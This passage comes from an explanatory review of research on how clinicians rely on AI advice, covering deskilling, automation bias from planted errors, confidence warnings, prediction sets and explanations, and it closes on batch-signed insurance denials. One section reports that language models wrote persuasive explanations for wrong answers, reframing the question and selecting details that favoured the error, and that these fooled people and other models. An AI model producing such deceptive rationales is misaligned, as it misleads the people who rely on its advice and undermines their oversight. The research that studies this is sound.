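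The results with the AI switched on add to the doubt. According to a press release reposted by Digitpatrox, doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of those examinations, also below the original 28.4%. Both rates would fall if the later patients had fewer adenomas. They might also fall if exposure to AI had made the doctors less careful even when they had its help. All of these rates are uncertain enough that chance could explain part of the pattern.

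### Norwegian doctors after the AI was gone

Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each doctor worked first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The researchers recorded how often the doctors found a polyp (any growth on the bowel wall) of at least 5 millimetres.

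| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The AI helped the less experienced doctors while they had it. After adjustment for differences between patients, neither group's detection rate clearly differed between the periods before and after AI use.

"No clear change" does not rule out some loss. In the Norwegian study, the experienced doctors' odds of finding a polyp after AI were 0.93 times what they had been before (95% confidence interval 0.76 to 1.12), compared with 0.69 (0.53 to 0.89) in the Polish study. The Norwegian result therefore makes a lasting loss as large as the Polish estimate unlikely, but a 15% or 20% reduction in the odds would be compatible with both studies.

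Both results could also be correct, because the studies measured different things. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the loss may be temporary, since the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days while the Norwegian doctors had stopped. In Poland, the number of advanced adenomas, which are larger or more abnormal, hardly changed (0.062 per examination before and 0.063 after), so the doctors may mainly have missed small growths. The Norwegian measure leaves out anything under 5 millimetres, so it could not detect such a loss. It is also uncertain how much harm the loss would do. The review *Human-machine collaboration in colorectal cancer screening* points out that nobody has yet shown that finding more very small polyps reduces deaths from bowel cancer.

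The Norwegian study has no comparison group either. The less experienced doctors had about 17 months of extra practice between the first and last phases and should have improved, so a steady rate could hide a loss offset by ordinary learning. Three of the seven performed 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase, which makes their results very uncertain. A Japanese study by Okumura and colleagues found no decline in unaided detection over three years. The editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* calls this reassuring, but Pedersen and colleagues note that here, too, doctors may change for other reasons over such a long period.

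| | Korom and colleagues | Budzyń and colleagues | Pedersen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison | With and without the tool in the same months | Before and after AI arrived | Before AI and after its removal |
| Group without exposure to AI | Yes | No | No |
| AI during the measurement | Still in use | Off that day, on other days | Removed |
| Apparent change | Improvement | Decline | No clear change |

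None of the three studies combined a comparison group with a test of unaided performance, and researchers need both to find out whether AI changes lasting skill. They could randomly assign doctors to work with or without AI for several months, then remove it from everyone and compare how the two groups perform over the same weeks. Penda already has most of what this would require, because it can assign the tool at random and run it without showing its alerts. It could hide the alerts from every clinician for a month and have physicians rate the notes without knowing which group each clinician had been in.

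## Doctors given wrong advice and the effect of showing uncertainty

Penda's clinicians seldom received bad advice. To study how doctors respond to bad advice, researchers plant errors in it and count how often doctors follow them. Some have also tested whether a warning or a confidence figure helps doctors notice the errors.

### Radiologists and a made-up AI

In 2023, Thomas Dratsch and colleagues published *Automation Bias in Mammography*. They asked 27 radiologists to sort 50 mammograms into the standard BI-RADS categories, which grade how suspicious an image looks. The radiologists believed that a new AI system was suggesting a category for each image, but the researchers had made the suggestions up. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish the system's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

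| Radiologists | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience made almost no difference when the AI's suggestions were correct. When the suggestions were wrong, very experienced radiologists did more than twice as well as inexperienced ones but still got over half of the images wrong.

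Experience gave more protection in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*. Nine readers looked for aneurysms (bulges in an artery wall) on 20 brain scans, with and without AI. On some scans, the AI wrongly marked harmless vessels. Inexperienced readers called these scans unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without the AI, but in only 7 with it. The count fell from 18 to 14 among moderately experienced readers and stayed at 19 among very experienced ones. Thirty readings are too few to rule out a modest effect on the last group.

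AI can mislead doctors by failing to mark a cancer, too. Sánchez describes an eye-tracking study in which ten British breast-screening readers examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. The readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% to 39% where the AI had missed a cancer. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* adds that they looked at these images less closely, with fewer and shorter fixations.

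In another experiment that Sánchez cites, researchers gave physicians the same wrong advice but told some that it came from an AI and others that it came from a human expert. The wrong advice reduced accuracy to a similar extent in both groups.

### From planted errors to everyday harm

Applying Dratsch's figures directly to a real clinic would greatly exaggerate the harm, because 30% of the suggestions in the main part of the experiment were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists were 60 percentage points less accurate with a wrong suggestion than with a right one, which at a 30% error rate means about 180 extra mistakes per 1,000 mammograms. If a real system were wrong 2% of the time and radiologists responded in the same way, there would be 12 extra mistakes per 1,000.

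But an experiment with a 2% error rate would take far too long. The 27 radiologists made 324 ratings while being shown a wrong suggestion. To collect as many at a 2% error rate, each radiologist would have to read 600 mammograms instead of 40. Planting errors is therefore a practical way to measure what share of errors people catch, although it can't measure how many patients a system harms.

Even the share may differ in practice. People who keep seeing errors have reason to become suspicious, so radiologists whose software has been right for weeks might catch fewer of its errors. But Sánchez notes that the readings had no clinical consequences, and radiologists may check more carefully when a patient depends on the result.

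### Trained doctors and flawed ChatGPT answers

In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Ihsan Qazi of Lahore University of Management Sciences and colleagues describe a trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan. All had completed 20 hours of training, which covered how to write prompts for a language model and evaluate its answers critically.

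In the summer of 2025, the doctors had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. They could choose to consult a recommendation from ChatGPT-4o on each case. Half of the doctors had access to the original recommendations. For the other half, the researchers had inserted errors into three of the six. Three physicians who did not know which group a doctor was in scored the answers on the list of possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, and the proposed next steps.

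Doctors given error-free advice scored 84.9% on average, and those given flawed advice scored 73.3%. The raw gap is 11.6 points, but the researchers' adjusted estimate is 14.0 (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The adjustment is meant to correct for differences in skill between the groups, which can easily arise by chance with only 22 doctors in each. Because the adjusted gap is larger, the doctors given flawed advice would presumably have scored slightly higher than the others if everyone had received the same advice.

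Both gaps are averages over six cases, only three of which contained errors. If we assume that the two sets of cases were equally hard and that the errors did not affect how doctors handled the other three, then the entire loss comes from the cases with errors, where each gap is twice the average.

| | Right advice | Wrong advice (estimate) |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | about 62% |
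| First-choice diagnosis correct | 90.5% | about 62% |

These estimates use the raw scores. With the adjusted gap, the loss on the flawed cases would be 28 points instead of 23.

The doctors still reached the right diagnosis in about three in five of the flawed cases, but some may not have seen the errors. According to NEJM Clinician, about 70% of participants in each group consulted ChatGPT. Its errors could not have misled the rest, so those who consulted it must have lost more on average than the group as a whole, perhaps 40 points on a flawed case.

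The trial shows that wrong advice can still mislead doctors after 20 hours of training. As Sánchez points out, there was no untrained group for comparison, so the training may still have helped.

There was also no group without ChatGPT, so we can't tell whether partly wrong advice was worse than none. Other trials found different gains from giving doctors a language model. Managed Healthcare Executive (2026) reports a Pakistani trial in which 58 physicians scored 71.4% with a model and 42.6% without one. In a trial by Goh and colleagues that Sánchez reviews, 50 physicians scored 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. Those physicians may have given good advice too little weight, so a warning that makes doctors more sceptical could do harm as well as good.

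### A traffic light for each recommendation

*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, preprint, June 2026) tested such a warning. Seventy-two AI-trained physicians assessed six cases, and all could consult advice from ChatGPT-5.1, which contained planted errors in three of the cases. Half saw the advice alone. The other half also saw how accurate ChatGPT had been on standard medical tests, together with an accuracy rating and a coloured light for each recommendation.

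The rating was the average of three language models' confidence in the recommendation. According to the plan that Lahore University of Management Sciences registered for the trial, the models were Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1, so one of the three had also given the advice. The light was red if this average was below ChatGPT's usual accuracy, orange if it was above that but below 100%, and green only at 100%.

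Physicians who saw the warnings scored 7.6 points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). Qazi and colleagues conclude that such warnings could be a scalable way to preserve clinical judgement. However, the interval is wide, and the trial can't separate the effect of showing ChatGPT's general accuracy from that of the case-by-case rating and light. The general accuracy figure is the same for every case, so it can make doctors more cautious, but only the rating and light can help them work out which answer is wrong.

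The 7.6 points are also an average over three cases with right advice and three with wrong advice. Different effects on the two kinds of case could produce the same average but have very different consequences in a clinic where only 5% of the advice is wrong.

| Effect of the warnings on doctors' scores | Advice right | Advice wrong | Average in the trial (half wrong) | Average in the clinic (5% wrong) |
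|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors catch errors and still use good advice | 0 | +15.2 | +7.6 | +0.8 |
| Doctors catch errors but doubt good advice too | −4 | +19.2 | +7.6 | −2.8 |

In the second row, the warnings help doctors catch errors but make their overall performance worse. A hospital would therefore need both results separately, and an estimate of how often its own system is wrong, before introducing the warning light.

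### How agreement becomes a warning

This kind of traffic light relies on models making different mistakes. Suppose ChatGPT is right 80% of the time. In one case it recommends the correct diagnosis, and the three models rate their confidence in it at 95%, 90% and 97%. The average is 94%, so the light is orange. In another case the recommendation is wrong, and the ratings are 70%, 35% and 60%. The average is 55%, so the light is red and the doctor knows to look again.

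Averaging can hide one model's low confidence. If two models are 100% confident and the third is only 50% confident, the average is 83% and the light is orange, just as it would be if all three were 83% confident. A doctor might want to know that one model was much less confident than the others, and why.

The colours also depend on calibration, since the rule compares stated confidence with actual accuracy. If the models are overconfident, as Choi and colleagues found with questions involving images, some wrong recommendations that should get a red light will get an orange one.

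Shared errors are a more serious problem. Suppose 100 of 1,000 recommendations are wrong, and each of three models misses 20 of those 100. For simplicity, assume that a flag from any model triggers a warning and that no model flags a correct recommendation. If the models fail independently, all three miss a given error only 0.8% of the time (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2), so about one wrong recommendation has no warning. If they all miss the same 20, none of those 20 has a warning. Each model is equally accurate in both cases, but about one in 1,100 recommendations without a warning is wrong in the first case, compared with one in 46 in the second.

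Models might make the same errors because they learned from similar texts, or because the case description they all receive leaves out a crucial fact. Qiu and colleagues found in their diagnostic study that asking one model repeatedly does not reliably protect against errors either.

The Pakistani trial probably made the warning look more reliable than it would be in practice. The researchers inserted the errors themselves, so the three models were checking mistakes that none of them had made. When ChatGPT makes a mistake, GPT-5.1 may well rate it highly, because it is the same model and will judge the reasoning behind it to be sound. A better test would use mistakes that ChatGPT had made.

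### Confidence scores that can be trusted

A simpler display shows the system's confidence in each answer. According to Medical Xpress (2023), Dratsch suggested guarding against automation bias by showing users the probability of each output, teaching them how the system reaches its answers, and making them feel accountable for their decisions.

Whether a confidence score helps depends heavily on how well calibrated it is. Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues (2026), in *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, had 184 people solve logic puzzles with AI advice. Each participant saw both well-calibrated and miscalibrated confidence scores. The well-calibrated scores improved accuracy by 20% (95% confidence interval 18% to 23%), while the miscalibrated scores improved it by only 2% (0% to 4%).

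Miscalibrated AI confidence scores tended to make people accept wrong recommendations when the score was high and reject correct ones when it was low. Participants also found the AI more useful when its stated confidence was high, which gives companies an incentive to sell software that overstates its confidence.

Logic puzzles are very different from medicine, and even an accurate score can mislead a doctor who counts the same evidence twice, as the radiologists in the chest X-ray experiment apparently did.

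### Two patients with the same 50%

A single score also doesn't show why the system is unsure. Holstein, Böcking and colleagues (2025), in *Balancing the Unknown*, distinguish aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from variation in the outcomes themselves, from epistemic uncertainty, which comes from gaps in the system's knowledge. They studied how people respond to each in two experiments on estimating house prices with AI advice. In the first, they attributed the AI's uncertainty to only one of the two sources. In the second, they showed how much came from each.

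The distinction could matter to a doctor. Suppose software gives two patients each a 50% chance of having a tumour. The first patient's X-ray shows a shadow like thousands in the training data, half of which turned out to be tumours and half scars, so the 50% is well founded. The second patient had part of a lung removed years ago, and the training data contains hardly any X-rays like that, so the 50% is little more than a guess.

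For the first patient, the doctor should look for more facts, such as an earlier X-ray. Holstein and colleagues point out that adding a relevant variable can reduce even aleatoric uncertainty. More training examples would not help, because the software's training already covers how such shadows tend to turn out. For the second patient, she should give the software's figure little weight and ask a colleague who has read many X-rays taken after lung surgery.

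This advice depends on software separating the two kinds of doubt, which is difficult. One method is to train several models and measure how much their predictions for a case differ, since predictions tend to vary more where training examples are scarce. Holstein and colleagues note that such estimates often need further calibration. The software may also report high confidence for an unfamiliar image, which leaves the doctor with no warning of either kind of doubt.

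### Listing the diagnoses that remain possible

Software can also show uncertainty by listing several possible answers instead of one. Statisticians call such a list a prediction set, and a method called conformal prediction can build these sets so that they contain the right answer at a chosen rate.

Suppose a hospital wants its software to produce lists of possible diagnoses that include the right one 90% of the time. It takes 1,000 past patients with confirmed diagnoses and looks up the probability the software gave to each patient's correct diagnosis. For 900 of them, that probability was at least 8%. For each new patient, the software then lists every diagnosis with a probability of at least 8%. If new patients resemble the past ones, about 90% of the lists will include the right diagnosis.

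For a patient with a 93% probability of pneumonia, the list has one entry. Another patient might have a 45% probability of pneumonia, 30% of a blood clot in the lung and 15% of heart failure. The three entries on this patient's list show the doctor that the case is uncertain and which conditions to rule out. A red light or a score of 45% would not show the doctor the alternatives.

The 90% applies to all patients together and can hide large differences between groups. If nine in ten patients have common illnesses and their lists are right 93% of the time, the overall rate is still about 90% even if the lists for everyone else are right only 60% of the time. A short list can therefore be falsely reassuring for a patient with a rare disease. Doctors may also stop considering diagnoses that aren't on the list, which would be another form of automation bias.

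The method does not require the software's probabilities to be calibrated, which is an advantage over a plain confidence score. But it needs past cases that resemble the new ones, and lists that are too long give a doctor little help. Only experiments with doctors can show how well they decide with such lists, because that is different from how often the lists contain the right answer.

### Sixty patients who contradicted the AI

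*Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) tested whether doctors discover that a system is bad by watching what happens to their patients. In two online experiments, 223 physicians each treated 60 fictitious patients for an invented disease. An AI had supposedly classified 30 of the patients as highly sensitive to an experimental drug and 30 as less sensitive. The physicians decided whether to give each patient the drug, then immediately saw whether the patient recovered.

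The labels were meaningless, because the drug had the same effect in both groups. It helped in the first experiment and did nothing in the second. At the end, physicians rated its effectiveness for each group from 0 to 100.

| | First experiment (105 physicians) | Second experiment (118 physicians) |
|---|---|---|
| Recovered with the drug | 70% | 70% |
| Recovered without it | 20% | 70% |
| "Highly sensitive" patients given the drug | 89% | 78% |
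| "Less sensitive" patients given the drug | 56% | 37% |
| Rated effectiveness, "highly sensitive" | 69.5 | 67.6 |
| Rated effectiveness, "less sensitive" | 51.0 | 47.2 |
| Correct rating for both groups | 50 | 0 |

The physicians treated the two groups differently and came to believe that the drug worked better in the group the AI had favoured. In the second experiment, they also judged an ineffective drug to be substantially effective.

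The physicians' own choices helped make the label look right. In the first experiment, about 65% of the "highly sensitive" patients would have recovered, compared with 48% of the others, only because more of them got the drug. To discover the mistake, a physician had to look only at treated patients and compare the two groups, since 70% of treated patients recovered whatever their label. In the second experiment, she had to compare treated with untreated patients, but the average physician left only six or seven "highly sensitive" patients untreated, so she had little to compare.

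In the first experiment, physicians who rated the AI as more reliable did not follow the labels significantly more than the rest. The average reliability rating was 3.65 out of 5.

Vinas and colleagues acknowledge that following the labels may have been reasonable at first, because the physicians knew nothing about the disease and nobody had told them whether the AI had been tested. In practice, doctors would also have a patient's history to go on. This is a good defence of the early treatment decisions, but a weaker one of the final ratings, which the physicians gave after seeing 60 outcomes.

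The experiments also can't show that the AI caused the problem, since all the physicians saw its labels. In an earlier version, members of the public responded in much the same way to labels that the researchers had not presented as coming from an AI. Part of the problem is probably that people struggle to keep count of four groups at once (treated and untreated patients under each label). Software could count for them and show each group's recovery rate beside the label. In the first experiment, a physician would then have seen that about 70% of treated patients recovered under each label.

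## Explanations attached to right and wrong recommendations

Confidence scores and lists of diagnoses can show a doctor that a case is doubtful, but not why. Explanations are supposed to help her spot a bad recommendation by showing her the reasons for it. The FDA has asked developers to make the logic of medical AI transparent so that clinicians can review it, according to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*.

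### Heatmaps over the wrong part of the X-ray

*Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and Shepard, 2023) tested this idea with 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. In an online survey, the clinicians read nine cases of patients with acute respiratory failure. Each case included the patient's symptoms, examination findings, laboratory results and chest X-ray. For each patient, they judged separately whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (a long-term lung disease) was present.

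Clinicians judged the first two cases without AI, and 73% of their judgements were right. For the next six, they saw an AI model's rating for each condition. A group of 226 clinicians also saw a heatmap on the X-ray highlighting the areas that had most influenced the model, while the other 231 saw only the ratings.

Some ratings came from a reasonably accurate model and others from models that the researchers had deliberately biased. One biased model rated pneumonia as likely if the patient was 80 or older. The researchers had trained it to predict age, so its heatmap highlighted signs of age, such as low bone density, instead of the lungs.

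| | AI rating only | AI rating and heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | 75.9% (+2.9 points) | 77.4% (+4.4 points) |
| Biased model | 61.7% (−11.3 points) | 63.9% (−9.1 points) |

With heatmaps, clinicians regained only about two of the 11 points they had lost to the biased models, a difference that was not statistically significant. Most of the loss without heatmaps came from lower specificity, meaning clinicians more often diagnosed conditions the patients didn't have. Jabbour told The Hospitalist that the team had expected clinicians to notice such obviously irrelevant highlights and ignore the ratings.

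Clinicians' loss was 9.1 points with heatmaps and 11.3 points without them, so the heatmaps did not cause the harm, although they failed to undo it. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) cites the 9.1-point loss to argue that transparency can be counterproductive, but omits the larger loss without heatmaps. Taken at face value, the figures slightly favour heatmaps. Without them, the AI would help overall as long as fewer than 20% of cases came from a biased model (2.9 ÷ (2.9 + 11.3) ≈ 0.20). With them, the limit would be 33%, though chance could explain much of that difference.

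The experiment was a web survey, which is unlike a hospital ward, and it ran from April 2022 to January 2023 with an older kind of image model. But *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a review, describes another test of highlighted images with similar results. Thirty-five neurosurgeons reading brain MRI scans were 82.5% accurate alone, 87.7% with an AI prediction and 88.5% when highlights accompanied the prediction. The gain from adding highlights was not statistically significant. More recent experiments often use language models, whose explanations are written in sentences.

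### Where the argument for explanations fails

The usual argument for explanations has two premises and a conclusion:

1. An explanation shows the grounds for a recommendation.
2. The expert can judge whether those grounds are good.
3. The expert will therefore reject recommendations that rest on bad grounds.

An explanation may not show the real grounds for a recommendation. *Study on the Helpfulness of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2024) describes an experiment by Lakkaraju and Bastani with an AI that based bail decisions on prohibited features such as race or gender. The 41 participants were 9.8 times as likely to trust the AI when they saw a misleading explanation, although its decisions were the same. A misleading explanation can look normal. If race and postcode are closely related in the data, for example, an explanation based on postcode could match nearly all the decisions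 without mentioning race.

Language models make this problem worse because they can write reasons for almost any answer. In *LLM-Generated Black-box Explanations Can Be Adversarially Helpful* (2024), researchers asked models to explain incorrect answers. The models often reframed the question or selected details that favoured the wrong answer, and their explanations convinced both people and other language models. But people and models did not agree on which explanations were convincing. The correlation between their ratings of individual items never exceeded 0.1, so a developer can't use a language model to predict which explanations will mislead people.

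In the respiratory failure experiment, however, the heatmaps did show what the model relied on. The biased model used bone density, and its heatmaps highlighted bones. The argument must therefore have failed at a later step.

One possible reason is that a heatmap shows which part of an image affected the model's score, but not which features of that part mattered. If the software highlights the shadow on the woman's X-ray, the radiologist can't tell from the highlight whether an irregular edge or just the brightness of the patch affected the score. If the area looks suspicious, the radiologist might assume that the a feature she noticed also affected the score. Jabbour similarly says that the clinician has to understand what the explanation is communicating as well as the explanation itself.

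Checking explanations also takes time. If a radiologist spends 30 seconds on the explanation for each of 100 scans, and the software is wrong on two, she will spend 50 minutes to find at most two errors. She might do better to spend that time on the scans she already doubts.

People may also choose not to see an AI's explanations. Rand (2026) describes an experiment by Alex Chan of Harvard Business School in which participants acted as loan officers. They often declined to see why an AI had rated one borrower riskier than another, although the explanation could have revealed whether race or gender had affected the rating. They were most likely to decline when their bonuses depended on repayment.

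Even someone who reads an explanation carefully may accept bad advice, because a well-written reason can be persuasive whether or not it is true.

### Good prose for a wrong diagnosis

Xu, Duhaime and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, tested AI explanations with 623 lay people and 153 primary care physicians, who diagnosed skin conditions from photographs. Some saw only the AI's answer, while others also saw pictures of similar conditions or an explanation written by a language model.

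Digital Health Insights' *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (2026) reports that, in the version of the study published in *Nature Medicine* in August 2026, written explanations raised lay people's accuracy by 13.4% when the AI was right, more than the other kinds of help did. When the AI was wrong, their accuracy fell by 21.1% with a written explanation and 14.6% with the answer alone. They also often became more confident in wrong answers. According to MIT's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, lay people found explanations more convincing when they were vague or generic. A vague statement such as "the border shows concerning features" is hard to disprove by looking at the photograph.

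The physicians were much better at resisting wrong advice. Their accuracy improved by 17.7% with written explanations and 25.8% with the answer alone, a difference that was not statistically significant. But their confidence matched their accuracy more closely with the explanations. The explanations may therefore have made uncertainty more visible to physicians without reducing their errors. A patient would benefit from this only if the physician acted on the doubt or told someone.

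These physicians resisted bad advice better than the hospital clinicians in the earlier experiment. This may be because a physician can check a claim about a skin lesion directly against the photograph, whereas identifying the cause of respiratory failure requires evidence from several sources. The experiments also used different models and errors, so this is only a guess.

Novices with some medical knowledge seem to be vulnerable to misleading explanations. In *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration*, Teng, Tan and colleagues (2026) report a randomised trial with 111 junior medical students. Misleading explanations significantly lowered the students' diagnostic accuracy, while correct explanations did not significantly raise it compared with no explanation. The students' confidence did not reliably distinguish their right answers from their wrong ones,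 so a supervisor could not have used it to decide which diagnoses to check. Teng and colleagues conclude that false explanations harm such students more than correct ones help them. The harm is well supported, but a trial of this size could have missed a modest benefit.

In *Fool Me Once?* (2024), 85 doctors and medical students each read 80 chest X-rays with different kinds of AI explanation. Written explanations led to overreliance, although combining them with highlighted regions was more useful than either alone. Explanations did harm when their quality did not match that of the advice, for example when correct advice came with an explanation containing many errors.

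### Clearer reasons and more trust

In *Unveiling the hidden layer*, Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues (2026) studied how an explanation can make people both more critical and more trusting. They asked 200 people recruited online to judge whether each of 12 used cars was worth more than $15,000. Participants gave their own answer, saw the AI's and then made a final decision. For about half of them, the AI's answer came with an explanation of how the car's features had affected it.

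The explanations used a common method called SHAP, which starts from the model's average output and calculates how much each feature raises or lowers it. In an invented example, the model's average output is a 50% chance that a car is worth more than $15,000. For one car, low mileage adds 25 percentage points, the brand adds 15 and the car's age subtracts 10, which gives 80%. The figures always add up to the model's output, even when it is wrong, so they don't show whether the 80% is accurate.

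The AI was originally 98% accurate, but Matschak and colleagues altered some of its input so that half of its advice in the experiment was wrong. Afterwards, participants rated how transparent and competent the AI seemed and how responsible it was for the outcome. The researchers estimated how perceived transparency was related to adopting false advice, meaning that a participant abandoned a correct answer for the AI's wrong one. A positive coefficient means that higher perceived transparency went with adopting more false advice.

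| Route from perceived transparency to adopting false advice | Coefficient |
|---|---|
| Direct | −0.255 |
| Through more trust in the AI's competence | +0.211 |
| Through giving the AI more responsibility | +0.217 |
| Total | +0.173 |

Overall, participants who found the AI more transparent adopted more false advice. They tended to trust the AI more and give it more responsibility, and both were associated with adopting more false advice. Among participants with the same level of trust who gave the AI the same responsibility, those who found it more transparent adopted less false advice.

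They also adopted more correct advice, and the total coefficient (0.174) was almost identical to the one for false advice. So people who found the AI transparent were more willing to change their answers in general. Matschak and colleagues emphasise the harmful effect because the separate routes were statistically significant only for false advice.

The study is weaker evidence that explanations themselves do harm. The researchers assigned explanations at random, but they could not assign how transparent the AI seemed. Someone who followed its advice might have rated it as clear and competent afterwards to justify doing so. Comparing people with and without explanations avoids this problem, but the correlation between receiving an explanation and adopting false advice was only 0.105, which could easily be chance in a sample of 200.

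### Rejecting good ideas for persuasive reasons

People who screen proposals for new products or charities have no laboratory test to settle who is right, so a persuasive rationale could strongly influence them. In *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations*, Lane, Boussioux and colleagues studied 3,002 decisions by 228 people on 48 early-stage innovations. The proposals were real entries to a 2024 health competition run by MIT Solve, which supports social innovation. The Harvard Business School AI Institute describes 72 participants as experts and 156 as non-expert screeners.

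One group worked alone, another saw a language model's recommendation to accept or reject each proposal, and a third saw the recommendation with a written rationale. The researchers compared participants' decisions with those of an independent expert panel. Participants who saw the rationale followed the AI more often than those who saw only the recommendation, but their decisions were no better.

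If the AI's advice was mostly right, following it more often should have helped. Suppose the AI recommends rejecting 20 proposals, and the panel agrees with 15 of those recommendations. If evaluators follow 60% of the recommendations the panel agrees with and 60% of the others, they make 9 correct rejections and 3 wrong ones. At 80%, they make 12 correct rejections and 4 wrong ones, which is a clear improvement. The lack of improvement in the experiment suggests that the rationales made people give up good objections to the AI's advice as well as bad ones.

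*AI explanations may do more harm than good* (Wright, 2026) reports on a later version of the paper that supports this. The rationales made participants especially likely to follow recommendations to reject, so they rejected substantially more proposals against the panel's judgement. The researchers attribute this to people reading the persuasive text instead of checking the proposal themselves. An earlier version, *The Narrative AI Advantage?* (Ayoubi, Boussioux and colleagues, 2024), found that rationales influenced subjective judgements at every level of expertise.

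When evaluators reject a good proposal, the error is unlikely to be discovered because the proposal may never be tried, whereas the flaws in a weak proposal they accept will probably show up later. The written rationale for a rejection stays on file, where it can make the decision look well considered. The panel could also be wrong, since nobody yet knows which innovations would have succeeded.

### Explanations that are cheap to check

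An explanation can reveal an error only if it tends to look different when the recommendation is wrong. Suppose an AI is right in 80 of 100 cases, and a doctor reads two kinds of explanation. The first is fluent text that looks sound 90% of the time, whether the recommendation is right or wrong. The second points to evidence she can quickly verify, and it looks sound for 90% of right recommendations but only 30% of wrong ones.

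| | Chance the advice is right if the explanation looks sound | Chance it is right if the explanation looks unsound |
|---|---|---|
| Fluent text | 80% | 80% |
| Evidence she can check | 92% | 36% |

The fluent text doesn't help the doctor tell which advice to doubt. When the explanations give evidence she can check, 22 of the 100 look unsound, including those for 14 of the 20 wrong recommendations. She knows to look more closely at those 22, but the other six wrong recommendations come with explanations that look sound.

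Quotations linked to a source document, as in the court assistant, make checking easy, and a visible feature on an image can do the same. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, 76 dermatologists had a balanced accuracy (the average of sensitivity and specificity) of 79.9% with an AI's prediction alone and 82.7% with a prediction and an explanation. The gain was statistically significant, but only 34 dermatologists improved, while 20 got worse and 22 did not change.

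A doctor also has to learn which explanations to distrust. Suppose she sees 40 recommendations with heatmaps, and eight of the recommendations are wrong. If she later learns which eight, she may notice that six of their heatmaps highlighted areas outside the lungs, while only two of the other 32 did. She would not know that such a heatmap is a warning sign unless she learned which recommendations were wrong. If she had that information but no heatmaps, she would know that the AI is right 80% of the time but have less help spotting its errors.

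Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy*, found some support for this in their reanalysis of the 74 papers discussed earlier.

| | Results | Synergy (g) | 95% credible interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explanations without feedback on outcomes | 148 | −0.31 | −0.48 to −0.11 |
| Explanations with feedback on outcomes | 24 | 0.30 | −0.18 to 0.48 |

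The difference between the two was 0.60, with an interval from 0 to 0.94. In experiments without explanations, feedback made no clear difference. Berger and colleagues conclude that explanations increase synergy only when people can use feedback to learn how reliable the AI is.

That conclusion is stronger than the evidence. The positive estimate rests on 24 results, and the true effect could be zero. The experiments with feedback may also have differed in other ways, such as using easier tasks. Still, the idea is plausible, and a hospital could test it cheaply by giving radiologists old cases with the AI's original explanations and the confirmed diagnoses.

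### Reasons to doubt the recommendation

Most explanations in these experiments gave reasons for the AI's answer. To show how uncertain that answer was, an explanation would also have to include the evidence against it, the information the system lacked, and how often the system had been right in similar cases.

For the woman with the shadow on her lung, the usual explanation might be "suspicious nodule with an irregular edge". A more useful one would add that the collarbone covers half of the shadow and could make its edge look irregular, that no earlier X-ray was available, and that 45 of 100 past patients with similar findings had cancer. The radiologist can check the collarbone in seconds and ask for the earlier X-ray. The 45-in-100 figure is a confidence score that states what it is based on, and it also gives the family doctor a reason to arrange a follow-up if the shadow looks harmless.

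The 45 in 100 has to come from recorded outcomes, and the list of missing documents from a search of the patient's file. If a language model made them up to fit its recommendation, they would be as persuasive as any other fluent explanation and harder to question. Matschak and colleagues suggest warning users that an explanation may be imprecise in a particular case, but this helps only if the warning appears more often with wrong explanations than with right ones.

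Researchers can test whether an explanation reveals doubt by using the same explanation format for right and wrong advice and measuring people's confidence in each. In *Evaluation of a Deep Learning and XAI based Facial Phenotyping Tool*, participants identified genetic syndromes from photographs of faces, first without an AI and then with one. When the AI was wrong, their confidence fell by an average of 0.154 with an explanation and 0.056 without one. When the AI was right, their confidence rose by an average of 0.409 with an explanation and 0.296 without one. A hospital would want these changes, but the standard errors were large, so a bigger study would have to confirm them.

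## Signing off at volume in insurance and software

An explanation or a warning can help experts only if they have time to read it. In some jobs, people approve far more decisions than they could examine, so others can tell little from a signature about how carefully anyone looked. This has happened at a large American health insurer, according to former employees and internal documents, and a software company has moved closer to it since its programmers adopted AI.

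### A year's work in two months

Many US states require a doctor to review a claim before an insurer rejects it on medical grounds. In March 2023, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported how doctors at the insurer Cigna reviewed claims for common, fairly cheap tests and treatments, using a system Cigna calls PxDx, short for "procedure to diagnosis".

PxDx uses a list of procedures and the diagnoses for which Cigna will cover each one. After a patient has had a test, software compares the codes on the claim with the list. Cigna automatically pays claims that match and sends the rest to a medical director, a doctor it employs, who signs the denial. Former employees said that directors signed denials in batches without opening any patient's file. "We literally click and submit," said one, who estimated that 50 claims took ten seconds.

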